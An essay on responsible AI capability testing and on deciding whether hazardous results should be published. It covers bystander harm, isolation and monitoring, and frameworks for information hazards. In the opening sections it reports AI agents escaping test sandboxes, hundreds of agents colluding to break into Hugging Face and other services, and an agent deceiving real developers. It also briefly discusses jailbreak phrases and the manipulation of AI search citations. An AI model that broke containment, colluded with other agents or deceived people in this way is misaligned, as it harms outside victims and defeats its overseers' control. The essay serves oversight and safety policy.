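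A third company may also be involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. The developer and the testers should settle in their contract who will warn outsiders and who will compensate them, because a harmed outsider can't be expected to work out which of three organisations was at fault.

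### The intrusion into Hugging Face

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test in an isolated environment on models with reduced safeguards. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI found a few more such cases in other tests.

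METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They set out to explain the agents' behaviour, so their findings cover that more fully than the harm to the intrusion's victims.

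A tester's duty of care depends partly on how many agents they run. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of getting out of its test environment. A tester who runs one agent might accept that risk. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.998^1,200, or about 91%. If the agents can share what they find, one agent's success may be enough to let all of them out.

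Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its models five days later. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it has to prepare for criminals who might sell or leak the stolen material. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He still asked for redress, including $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

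### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing practices endanger the public and amount to a "public nuisance" under state law. He is asking a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

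California's central claim is that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

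OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be unfair to OpenAI, but it doesn't help OpenAI show that the danger was unforeseeable, because a careful tester would plan for a danger that every major lab knows about. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

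A win for the state might do little for most bystanders. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would total only $200,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though the judge could count them differently. The suit also asks OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. That could help a company with invoices from a security firm, but a volunteer who spent a weekend arguing with an AI has no financial loss to document, so the testers' own rules matter more to such people than the lawsuit does.

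### Isolation and simulated targets

The usual objection to stricter rules is that only realistic conditions show how an agent would really behave. This objection is much stronger against some precautions than others.

Isolation should be in proportion to the ability under test, but testers don't know what that ability is until they run the test. They can assume that a new model is more capable than the last one, start with the tightest set-up and loosen it only as results come in. AISI instead kept allowing internet access that it had judged acceptable for weaker models. It now says it will require a justification for internet access each time. OpenAI's experience suggests also having people outside the test team try to defeat the isolation before any agent runs.

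AISI defends internet access by arguing that a capable human attacker would have it. That is true, and a sealed test could understate what a model can do. But AISI also says it opened the connection so that agents could download tools, which testers can copy into a closed network beforehand. Comparing two simulated networks did not require access to a stranger's software project. Testers who cite realism should have to name the outside service the measurement needs and allow only that one.

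Tests should use simulated targets by default. For a test of social manipulation, this could mean a private copy of a code-hosting site on which paid staff play the maintainers. The argument for realism is stronger for such tests, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it learned this only because the targets were real.

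However, AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic says that in its three incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation and then broke into real systems. If models often can't tell a simulation from the real thing, a good simulation will bring out the same behaviour without a victim. If they can, real targets add information, and the tester should look for owners willing to provide them.

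### Permission from real owners

Companies already pay security firms to attack them. A few senior people approve the test and everyone else works as usual, so the test loses little realism. The Minnesota researchers could have asked the kernel's leading maintainers for permission and still sent their patches to reviewers who did not expect them. The Linux board's report proposed a guide to good practice for researchers who work with kernel developers.

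This kind of permission has limits. Employees have usually accepted some monitoring and testing as a condition of their work, but volunteers on a software project have not. A platform's owner can't consent for its customers or for other companies. In the OpenAI test, the agents used accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. Even a fully authorised test therefore needs a barrier that keeps it within the systems whose owners have agreed.

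Testing only organisations that give permission also skews the sample. Those most willing to invite an attack probably have good defences, so the results would understate the danger to a small hospital with old computers and no security staff. Testers should not attack such a hospital, but they can recover much of the missing information by building a copy of its network.

### Stopping the test and telling people

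AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. A stop procedure needs a real-time monitor, a list of permitted contacts, and a person with the authority to end the test without asking the researchers who want its results. Any contact not on the list should halt the run automatically.

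After stopping a run early, the team can still find out how far the agent would have gone by restarting from the same point with simulated people. False alarms would be a minor nuisance. If a monitor wrongly halted one run in twenty, AISI would have had to repeat about six of its 122 runs.

Prompt notice doesn't affect a test's realism, because it comes after the event. Testers should warn the people affected as soon as harm is possible, even if the cause is still unclear. They should also tell anyone who argued with a fake account that it was a machine, just as researchers debrief participants in a persuasion experiment. To their credit, AISI and OpenAI both told outsiders a good deal within weeks.

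But testers can notify people only about incidents they have detected. After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Victims will sometimes find the problem first and not know whom to contact. Testers could confidentially register the internet addresses their agents use with the large platforms and national cybersecurity agencies. Hugging Face might then have traced its intruder with a phone call, and neither the agent nor its target would have needed to know about the register during the test.

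### Repair and compensation

Repair starts with removing whatever the agent left behind and helping victims find out what it touched. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and admitted the company to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's cyber-capable models. This help is useful, but it costs OpenAI little and introduces the victim to its products. The $100 million in computing power that Delangue requested would have cost far more. It is hard to say whether that figure is reasonable without knowing what the intrusion cost.

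Individuals need something simpler, such as a fixed hourly payment for anyone who had to deal with a test agent. They wouldn't have to prove that the testers were careless. An LWN reader suggested paying the Linux reviewers for their time, and this scheme would have covered them. The payments would be small compared with the cost of running a frontier model through a large cyber test.

Compensating people afterwards does not make up for failing to ask their permission, and testers shouldn't plan to pay instead of asking. But compensation does make the team that wants realistic conditions pay for the damage those conditions cause. A team that considers realism essential should be willing to pay, and if it isn't, the realism was probably worth less than the team claimed.

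### Benchmarks made from other people's words

Some bystanders never learn that they were part of a test. A benchmark may contain people's conversations with a chatbot, or posts and profiles copied from the web. OpenAI, for example, used posts from Change My View to test persuasion. Developers have good reason to want such material, because invented requests are tidier than real ones. If a team wants to know whether a chatbot would help a stalker, or how it responds to someone in despair, real messages from such people are the best evidence.

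US rules exempt most research that only reuses publicly available information, so a review board may never examine these benchmarks closely. To use private chats, a company may rely on terms of service that users accepted with a click, though few users would have expected a chat about a personal crisis to become a test question. The chats also describe people who never accepted those terms, such as a former partner whose address or medical history a user typed in.

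The problem is most serious in tests of whether an AI system can work out private facts about a stranger. The tester needs correct answers to mark the guesses, so the answer key is a file of real people's ages, incomes, health problems or politics. A leak would expose the same facts the test was meant to help protect. Volunteers can supply their own posts and confirm the answers, but they are probably less private than average and may be easier for a model to profile.

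For tests that use conversations, a company can ask users to donate a particular chat after it has taken place, then change the names, places and events. To see whether the changes spoil the test, the company can run both versions of a few hundred donated chats and compare the scores. If the scores match, it doesn't need the originals. It should keep the set private for as long as donors may withdraw, because nobody can recall a file that strangers have already downloaded.

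Agent tests produce personal data by accident. The AISI transcripts contain the words of people who thought they were discussing a software project with other developers. AISI called Demir only "PERSON_C" in its technical report, but he later gave his name to Reuters.

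## Judging whether a result is too dangerous to publish

AISI left a bystander's name out of its incident report, and readers lost nothing they needed. Other omissions withhold information that readers need. For example, a test might show which stage of a laboratory project a chatbot helps with most. Publishing that detail would help other companies decide where to strengthen their filters, but it would also help an attacker decide when to consult the chatbot.

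One way to decide is to compare what publication would gain with what it would risk. The team should publish a detail if

B > Δp × H

where B is the benefit of publishing it, Δp is the amount by which publication raises the probability of serious misuse, and H is the harm that the misuse would do. B and H have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or lives.

### Only the change counts

An attack that would happen anyway does not count against publication, however terrible it would be. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack over the next ten years is 2% if the detail is withheld and 2.001% if it is published. Publication then raises the chance by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, and this increase is Δp. The 2% is a good reason to worry about the attack, but it has no bearing on whether to publish.

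The benefit of publishing a particular detail is also measured against not publishing it. It counts only as far as the detail speeds up repairs, improves research or helps the public judge a company's claims. If the team could get most of that benefit by phoning a few people, only the rest counts in favor of publishing.

H is the harm from the attack that publication would make more likely, which may be much less than the harm from the worst imaginable attack. If a biology paper includes a detail that would help someone poison a room, H is the harm from that poisoning, not from a pandemic.

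In this invented example, a team values the benefit of publishing the details of its result at $2 million, mainly because other developers would fix their filters some months sooner. It estimates that a successful attack would cause $50 billion in harm and that publishing would raise the probability of one by 1 in 100,000. The expected harm from publishing is then $500,000, a quarter of the benefit, so the team should publish.

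If the team underestimated the probability by a factor of ten and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm rises to $5 million and the team should withhold the detail. The decision changes at 1 in 25,000, which lies between the two estimates. No expert can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, because there is no long record of similar cases to count.

The benefit of publishing is easier to estimate accurately than the harm, and doing so can matter as much. If a private message to a dozen developers would provide $1.8 million of the $2 million benefit, publication adds only $200,000, which is less than even the lower estimate of the expected harm.

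So the formula rarely settles a close case and is more useful for finding out what two reviewers disagree about. They may disagree about how harmful the attack would be or about whether attackers already have the information, and each question needs different evidence.

### RAND's forms and risk matrix

The biological threats centre at RAND, a research institute, has to judge whether its own results are too dangerous to publish. Its framework, which Atanda and colleagues published in October 2025, uses forms and five-point scores instead of dollar values and tiny probabilities.

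The lead researcher fills in a form before submitting the project proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the other questions about hazards. Anyone else describes the worrying information, who might use it, how much harm they could do and how the team would limit the risk. The form also covers benefits, including those unrelated to security, that the world would lose if the team withheld the information. Filling it in usually takes less than half an hour.

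If the project goes ahead, the team fills in a longer form within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint. By then the researchers should have a better idea of what they will find. They score the likelihood of misuse from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain) on four questions, and answer others about whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to a culprit. They may answer "I don't know" to these other questions. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again to catch hazards that nobody expected.

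Impact is scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The average scores for likelihood and impact determine a square on a five-by-five matrix, and each square belongs to a risk group with its own recommendation.

| Risk group | Label | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No disclosure risk | Proceed, with no further action |
| Intermediate | Some disclosure risk | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive data |
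| High | Major disclosure risk | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major disclosure risk | Do not do the research |

Atanda and colleagues list four categories in their summary but three in part of their description of the method, apparently because the high and critical groups share a label. In practice there are four, since each group leads to a different recommendation. In their example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 falls in the intermediate group, so the team would publish its results without the methodology.

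The process usefully makes researchers think about publication before they have a result they are eager to publish, and again once they know what they found. But the last recommendation in the table can't help a team that reaches the critical group only at the final assessment, because by then it has done the research.

The matrix also scores only risks. Benefits appear on the first form, and managers are supposed to weigh them, but benefits don't affect where a project falls in the matrix. If their risks were equal, a result that could prevent an epidemic would get the same recommendation as one that interests only a few specialists.

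Coarse scores are a bigger problem for rare disasters. Atanda and colleagues warn that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall into the same band, and they recommend direct calculation for unlikely but severe events. In the invented example, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 would both score 1 for likelihood, so the matrix would produce the same recommendation for both, even though only one of these estimates favours publication. The matrix therefore works best for moderate risks, where the decision is easier anyway.

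### US rules since May 2025

The 2012 US federal rules on dual-use biology research dealt directly with publication. The government rewrote them in 2024, and the new version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 version, which the order set aside.

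The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), almost eleven months late.

The new policy, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, focuses on whether an experiment should happen. Before applying for funding, researchers must state in writing whether their work could fall under the ban, taking "informational" risks into account. If the work might be covered, they and a committee at their institution analyse the risks and benefits, and a single national body reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

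The US government is much less strict about what happens to the results. Authors describe their precautions to a journal if it asks. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure for risky papers. An agency can still limit information sharing as a condition of a grant, but the government's policy has no general test for deciding what to leave out of a paper.

It also handles small probabilities differently from the formula. An experiment "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers therefore don't have to consider every imaginable disaster. But when the harm is very large, a highly unlikely outcome can still account for most of the expected harm.

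The policy replaces the old list of named agents with risk-based assessment, as Pannu and colleagues had recommended for tests of AI models. They argued that lists miss new dangers and can create a false sense of security, though they conceded that lists are easier to follow, as scientists are now finding. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. It adds that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

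Most AI testing falls outside the ban, and testers get almost no guidance from any of this. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. The policy also includes nothing on how much a company should publish if it discovers that its chatbot can help someone grow a virus.

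### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Many arguments about publication depend on whether attackers or defenders would make better use of the information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge or can't apply it, while defenders gain little if no good remedy exists or the remedy is too expensive to spread.

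They were responding to an argument over GPT-2, a text-writing model. In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the larger versions immediately because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics based their case on the practice in computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of Salesforce, at first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness.

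The case for openness is strong for software because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. The case is weaker for locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. If a result concerns a virus with no vaccine, there may be no remedy to publish with it.

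Shevlane and Dafoe compare much AI misuse to flaws in physical locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, for example, and no patch can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. But they leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny, so a paper might still be worth publishing even if it made misuse worse.

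Their argument applies differently to different parts of a single test result. If testers find a phrase that gets past a chatbot's refusals, the company can block it on its own servers, which makes the phrase much less useful to an attacker unless it also works on other chatbots. If anyone can download the model, the old copies remain in use and the phrase stays useful. A fact about handling a dangerous organism stays useful whatever the company does to the chatbot.

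Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who know enough to use the information but not enough to work it out themselves. Al-Qaeda may have been near the bottom of this zone. Atanda and colleagues recount that its deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out an anthrax attack.

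Chatbots probably increase the number of people who can use a dangerous paper, because someone who can't follow it can now ask for an explanation. Publishing a paper may therefore be unwise today even if publishing an equally detailed one was reasonable in 2020. Publication may also make less difference to highly skilled people, since better AI lets them discover more on their own.

### "It is already known"

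The most common defence of publishing something sensitive is that the information is already available, and this defence is often correct. If every likely attacker already has the information, publishing it doesn't make an attack more likely. But information known to forty specialists, or scattered across a hundred web pages, may still be new to a potential attacker.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually well-supported version of the defence. The researchers studied whether ordinary web posts can influence the answers of AI search services, which read web pages and summarise them with citations. They invented a concept, posted articles about it, and found that eight of ten services cited the articles within a week.

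Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use those findings to spread falsehoods. They justify publishing by arguing that companies already sell this kind of influence, that the measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, and that without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. They reported their findings to all ten services and are withholding their tools and article templates.

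The researchers have good evidence that companies already sell this service. They found 13 providers and paid one $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The provider put up 13 posts within half an hour, and one AI search service was citing them an hour later. Few papers that describe something as already known include this kind of test.

Even so, the purchase shows only that the service exists. The paper also compares how quickly different AI services pick up new posts, which kinds of website they favour and how much difference extra posts make. Some sellers may have known all this from experience, but their customers and competitors probably didn't. The argument that the findings were already known is therefore stronger for the existence of the problem than for the measurements.

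The claim about defenders is plausible but untested. Liu and colleagues suggest several defences but say they have not evaluated any. Still, ten companies control the services and could change how they choose sources without the public having to act. The harm from one misleading answer is also limited, unlike the harm from a biological weapon. Publication seems right here, though the same three reasons would be much weaker for a paper about pathogens.

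Withholding the tools is a modest precaution, because the paper describes what the software does and a good programmer could rebuild it. People who can't program would have to pay someone, but the price of $14 would deter few of them.

A team relying on this defence should say who already knows the information and how the team found that out. A search by someone with no specialist training would be better evidence than an expert's impression, because experts forget how much they had to learn before they knew where to look. The team should also check that its paper doesn't create an attention hazard by gathering scattered facts into one place or singling out the useful ones.

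### "Others will find it anyway"

This phrase can mean two different things. One is that attackers will make the discovery themselves, which is a legitimate reason to lower the estimate of Δp. But the team should consider all the likely attackers, since most of them lack the laboratories that might let a government make the discovery without the paper.

The other claim is that another research group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five groups have the same hazardous result. If each publishes because it expects the others to, all five will be right, and the information will be public even though each might have preferred that it stay private.

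Researchers seem justified in taking a rival's forthcoming paper into account when its publication is certain and close, because withholding their own would then achieve almost nothing and lose whatever good it would have done. Usually, the rival's publication is neither certain nor close. Publishing can also weaken another group's decision to wait. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it to show that OpenAI's delay in releasing the original was futile, and their release helped undermine the delay.

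Delaying publication may be valuable even when someone else is bound to publish eventually. If defenders need six months to prepare and a rival group is a year away from publishing, keeping quiet gives the defenders enough time. A team that expects a rival to publish could also ask the rival about its plans rather than guess.

### Waiting before publishing

A team can't take back a detail once it has published it, but it can withhold the detail now and publish it later. This favours waiting when the team expects to learn something in the meantime.

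In the invented example, suppose the team thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. The expected harm then averages $2.75 million, so publishing now would lose $750,000, while withholding the detail permanently would gain and lose nothing. But suppose a month of consultation would show which estimate is right, and the delay would reduce the benefit of publication by a tenth, to $1.8 million. The team would then publish only if the lower probability were right, for a net gain of $1.3 million. There is a 50% chance of that, so waiting would gain $650,000 on average, which is better than publishing now or withholding permanently.

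The calculation assumes that someone will spend the month finding out whether the detail is safe to publish. Without a deadline and a named person responsible, a temporary delay easily becomes permanent, because the detail stays secret until somebody decides to publish it. The calculation also assumes that the delay does little harm. If an attack is already under way and the detail would help people stop it, waiting a month could do more harm than publishing.

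### When several teams have the same result

A secret may get out even if most of the people who know it are cautious. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want to do good and can each act alone. If the action would be harmful, one member who misjudges it is enough to cause the harm.

Suppose five teams have the same dangerous result, publishing it would be a mistake, and each team independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten teams, that chance rises to 65%. In general, if each of N teams has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

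The most optimistic team in this example decides for everyone, even though nobody is reckless or greedy. As the number of teams grows, the most optimistic one is likely to be more optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible case. Only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each kept it secret, until an American magazine pieced the mechanism together in the late 1970s and published it to challenge nuclear secrecy.

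They suggest that members of the group can pool what they know, follow an existing rule, or vote and accept the result. Voting helps a great deal in the example because three of the five teams would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1%. If the teams can't communicate, each can allow for the problem by publishing only when the case looks strong. In one version of their model, with four teams, each should hold back unless its estimate of the value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

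The 41% figure depends on the teams making their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and consult the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes. If the teams always agreed, the chance would be 10% no matter how many teams there were, and a vote wouldn't reduce it.

Pooling information also spreads the details that the teams are trying to contain. They can reduce this risk by discussing the type of result and its likely uses before anyone reveals specifics.

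The same arithmetic can also produce excessive caution. If five reviewers must all approve a paper that deserves publication, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Giving everyone a veto to avoid the unilateralist's curse therefore reduces the risk of wrongly publishing but raises the risk of wrongly withholding, whereas a majority vote protects against both.

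Bostrom and colleagues also consider a harder objection, that history owes a lot to people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that the vote could include people outside the group who would be affected.

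The second reply matters for AI companies. Suppose an employee believes that the company is hiding a dangerous test result. The colleagues who want to keep quiet all work for the company and may own shares in it, so their agreement is poor evidence that silence is best. The argument from the curse assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. It gives the employee a reason not to publish a hazardous transcript on their own, but much less reason to keep quiet about the test having gone badly.

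### The case against withholding

Opponents of secrecy can accept everything so far and still think that teams will withhold too much. They have a strong case.

Outsiders can't check a withheld result. A company may have reason to make its model look safe before a launch or frighteningly powerful to investors, and honest testers make mistakes too. Ho and Berg could criticise the widely used biology benchmarks because the designers had described how they made the questions. If the designers had kept everything secret for safety, developers might still be treating high scores on these tests of science knowledge as evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. A false alarm can also do harm by keeping a useful model from researchers who would have used it to develop medicines.

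Secrecy also makes people complacent. Legislators don't hold hearings about dangers they have never heard of, and hospitals don't prepare for them. The public can't tell a withheld danger from no danger, so people may take silence for reassurance. A company that knows its customers are unaware of a flaw has less reason to spend money on fixing it.

Publication can also improve defence. A team that shares its result privately has to guess who could help, and it may never have heard of the person with the solution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each qualified reader has a 1% chance of finding a remedy. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% if the team tells five of them, and over 99% if 500 read the paper. The formula is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here a larger group benefits the public.

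Reviewers who want to avoid blame will also lean towards secrecy, even if they think they are being neutral, because harm from a published paper is easier to trace than harm from a withheld one. If an attacker is caught with a printed copy of a paper, everyone will know who wrote it. But nobody will blame the committee that withheld a warning for the deaths in an epidemic that spread because a researcher in another country never saw it.

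Finally, a large enough figure for the harm can justify suppressing almost anything. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, raising its probability by one in a million has an expected cost of $10 million, which is more than most papers are worth by ordinary standards. Every virology paper might fail that test. The critics are right that this would be absurd, but the mistake is counting only the harm. A paper that makes the same pandemic one in a million less likely has an expected benefit of $10 million, so reviewers who use a catastrophic figure for the harm also have to count the catastrophes that publication might prevent.

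The strength of this case against secrecy depends on what a team wants to withhold. Extra readers speed up defence only where there is a remedy to find, and some of the 500 may be looking for ways to misuse the result. Pannu and colleagues note that attempts to restrict scientific information face serious practical and legal obstacles, and they recommend using "a scalpel rather than an ax". The objections to secrecy are very strong against hiding the fact that a model failed a test, the size of the effect or the general method, because people need those to check the claim and respond to it. They are much weaker against hiding an answer key or the most dangerous conversation in a set of transcripts. Few readers need that conversation to judge whether the chatbot is safe, and the team could show it privately to those who do.

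## What a public report should say and leave out

A team that wants to publish most of a result has to decide which few details are too dangerous to include. To help with that decision, the AI companies' association drew up a list in 2025 based on what a team can safely share. A group of researchers drew up another that year, based on what outsiders need to know to judge a test.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

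The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biological test into three tiers. The Forum based them on discussions among its member companies and outside experts. The default is for the team to share information more widely only if it is highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

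| Tier | Audience | Usually the same whatever the result | May change with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' background; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis; techniques for strengthening the model |
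| 3 | Those who must guard against the risk, such as the model's developer | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The right-hand column lists the eight of the 18 items whose disclosure can change with circumstances. A team would normally publish its main findings, for example, but might withhold them if they confirmed a new biological threat. It may share information about a weakness more widely once the developer has repaired it, or after a set period such as 12 months. According to the footnotes, a team may also be vaguer about the branch of biology and the participants after an alarming result, which brings the number of changeable items closer to ten.

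The Forum gives conflicting advice on whether to name a public model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It advises teams to name models that are already public, even if this increases the hazard, because outside security experts may then be able to help. But it also advises them not to name a model with such a weakness.

The experts also disagreed about whether to publish the techniques that testers use to get the most out of a model, such as extra training or software tools. Many wanted to, but without a consensus, the Forum put these techniques in the second tier. The Forum suggests that a public report could still give the number of hours spent or a general description such as "tool use".

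Under the Forum's rules, the detailed methods of uplift trials should stay within trusted networks or remain private. Active Site's researchers nevertheless registered their design publicly and described the trial at length, and the Forum helped fund their work. The rule is apparently flexible when a trial uses harmless materials.

### What readers infer from silence

The Forum notes that some experts think a team should be more open when it reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when it reports that the model has one. If the model can't help an attacker, describing the test reveals little that is useful to one, and outsiders need to be able to check the claim because people will rely on it for their safety. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the team may publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk, and withhold most of the potentially harmful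 detail.

Both halves of this rule are sensible, but readers who know it can infer from missing details that a model is more likely to be dangerous. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models have a certain dangerous ability, and that developers withhold the details for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. They would then withhold details for 18 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones. A reader who sees that a model's details are missing can raise their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 18 in 26, or 69%.

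If the developer publishes the overall risk level anyway, this inference adds little. Finer details are the bigger problem. If a report gives scores for eight laboratory topics and omits a ninth that appeared the year before, an attacker may learn which topic to ask about. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* therefore advises evaluators to analyse what others could infer from anything they share about bypassing a model's safeguards.

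A report may also omit a result because nobody ran the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), which compares seven developers, lists at least ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1. A reader could take that blank to mean that the model is safe, that the developer withheld its results, or that it neglected to test. It is better for a report to say what was not tested. In November, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cover chemical risk, which is a weakness in the testing, but one that readers can see.

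The obvious remedy is to decide what to publish before anyone sees the result. The team could commit to publishing the overall score, the experts' score, the margin of error and the risk level, and to withholding the scores on individual topics, whatever the results. In the example above, the reader's estimate would stay at 20% if the developer withheld the same details from every report. It also helps to commit to a publication date, because readers can infer as much from a delay as from missing details.

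If the team decides what to publish before it runs the tests, it will withhold some details that turn out to be harmless, and it may have promised to publish something that turns out to be dangerous. It needs an exception for dangerous results, although using the exception will alarm people. If the team promises to publish only general figures, it should rarely need the exception.

### The STREAM criteria

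A report could stay within the Forum's tiers and still tell readers very little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives 28 criteria, in six groups, for what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark must contain for outsiders to judge it. The criteria draw on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
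|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test addresses, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and an example question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how reliable the grading was |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they drew out its full ability |
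| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreements, how long staff had to consider the results, and what they expect of later models |

Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. A high mark means that outsiders can judge the test, not that the test was good or that the model is safe.

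McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries to illustrate the reporting they want. In one, a developer has registered in advance, with an outside body, that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the developer notes that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill and would lead to further tests. The developer adds that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't use. The entry is one paragraph long and contains nothing an attacker could use.

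This entry's advance registration fixes what the score means, so the company can't later set the danger threshold just above the model's result.

One of the two solutions STREAM offers for sensitive material is partial redaction. In a sample exam question, the organism and procedure are blacked out, but readers can still see how many steps are missing, roughly how long they were, and that the question is of about average difficulty.

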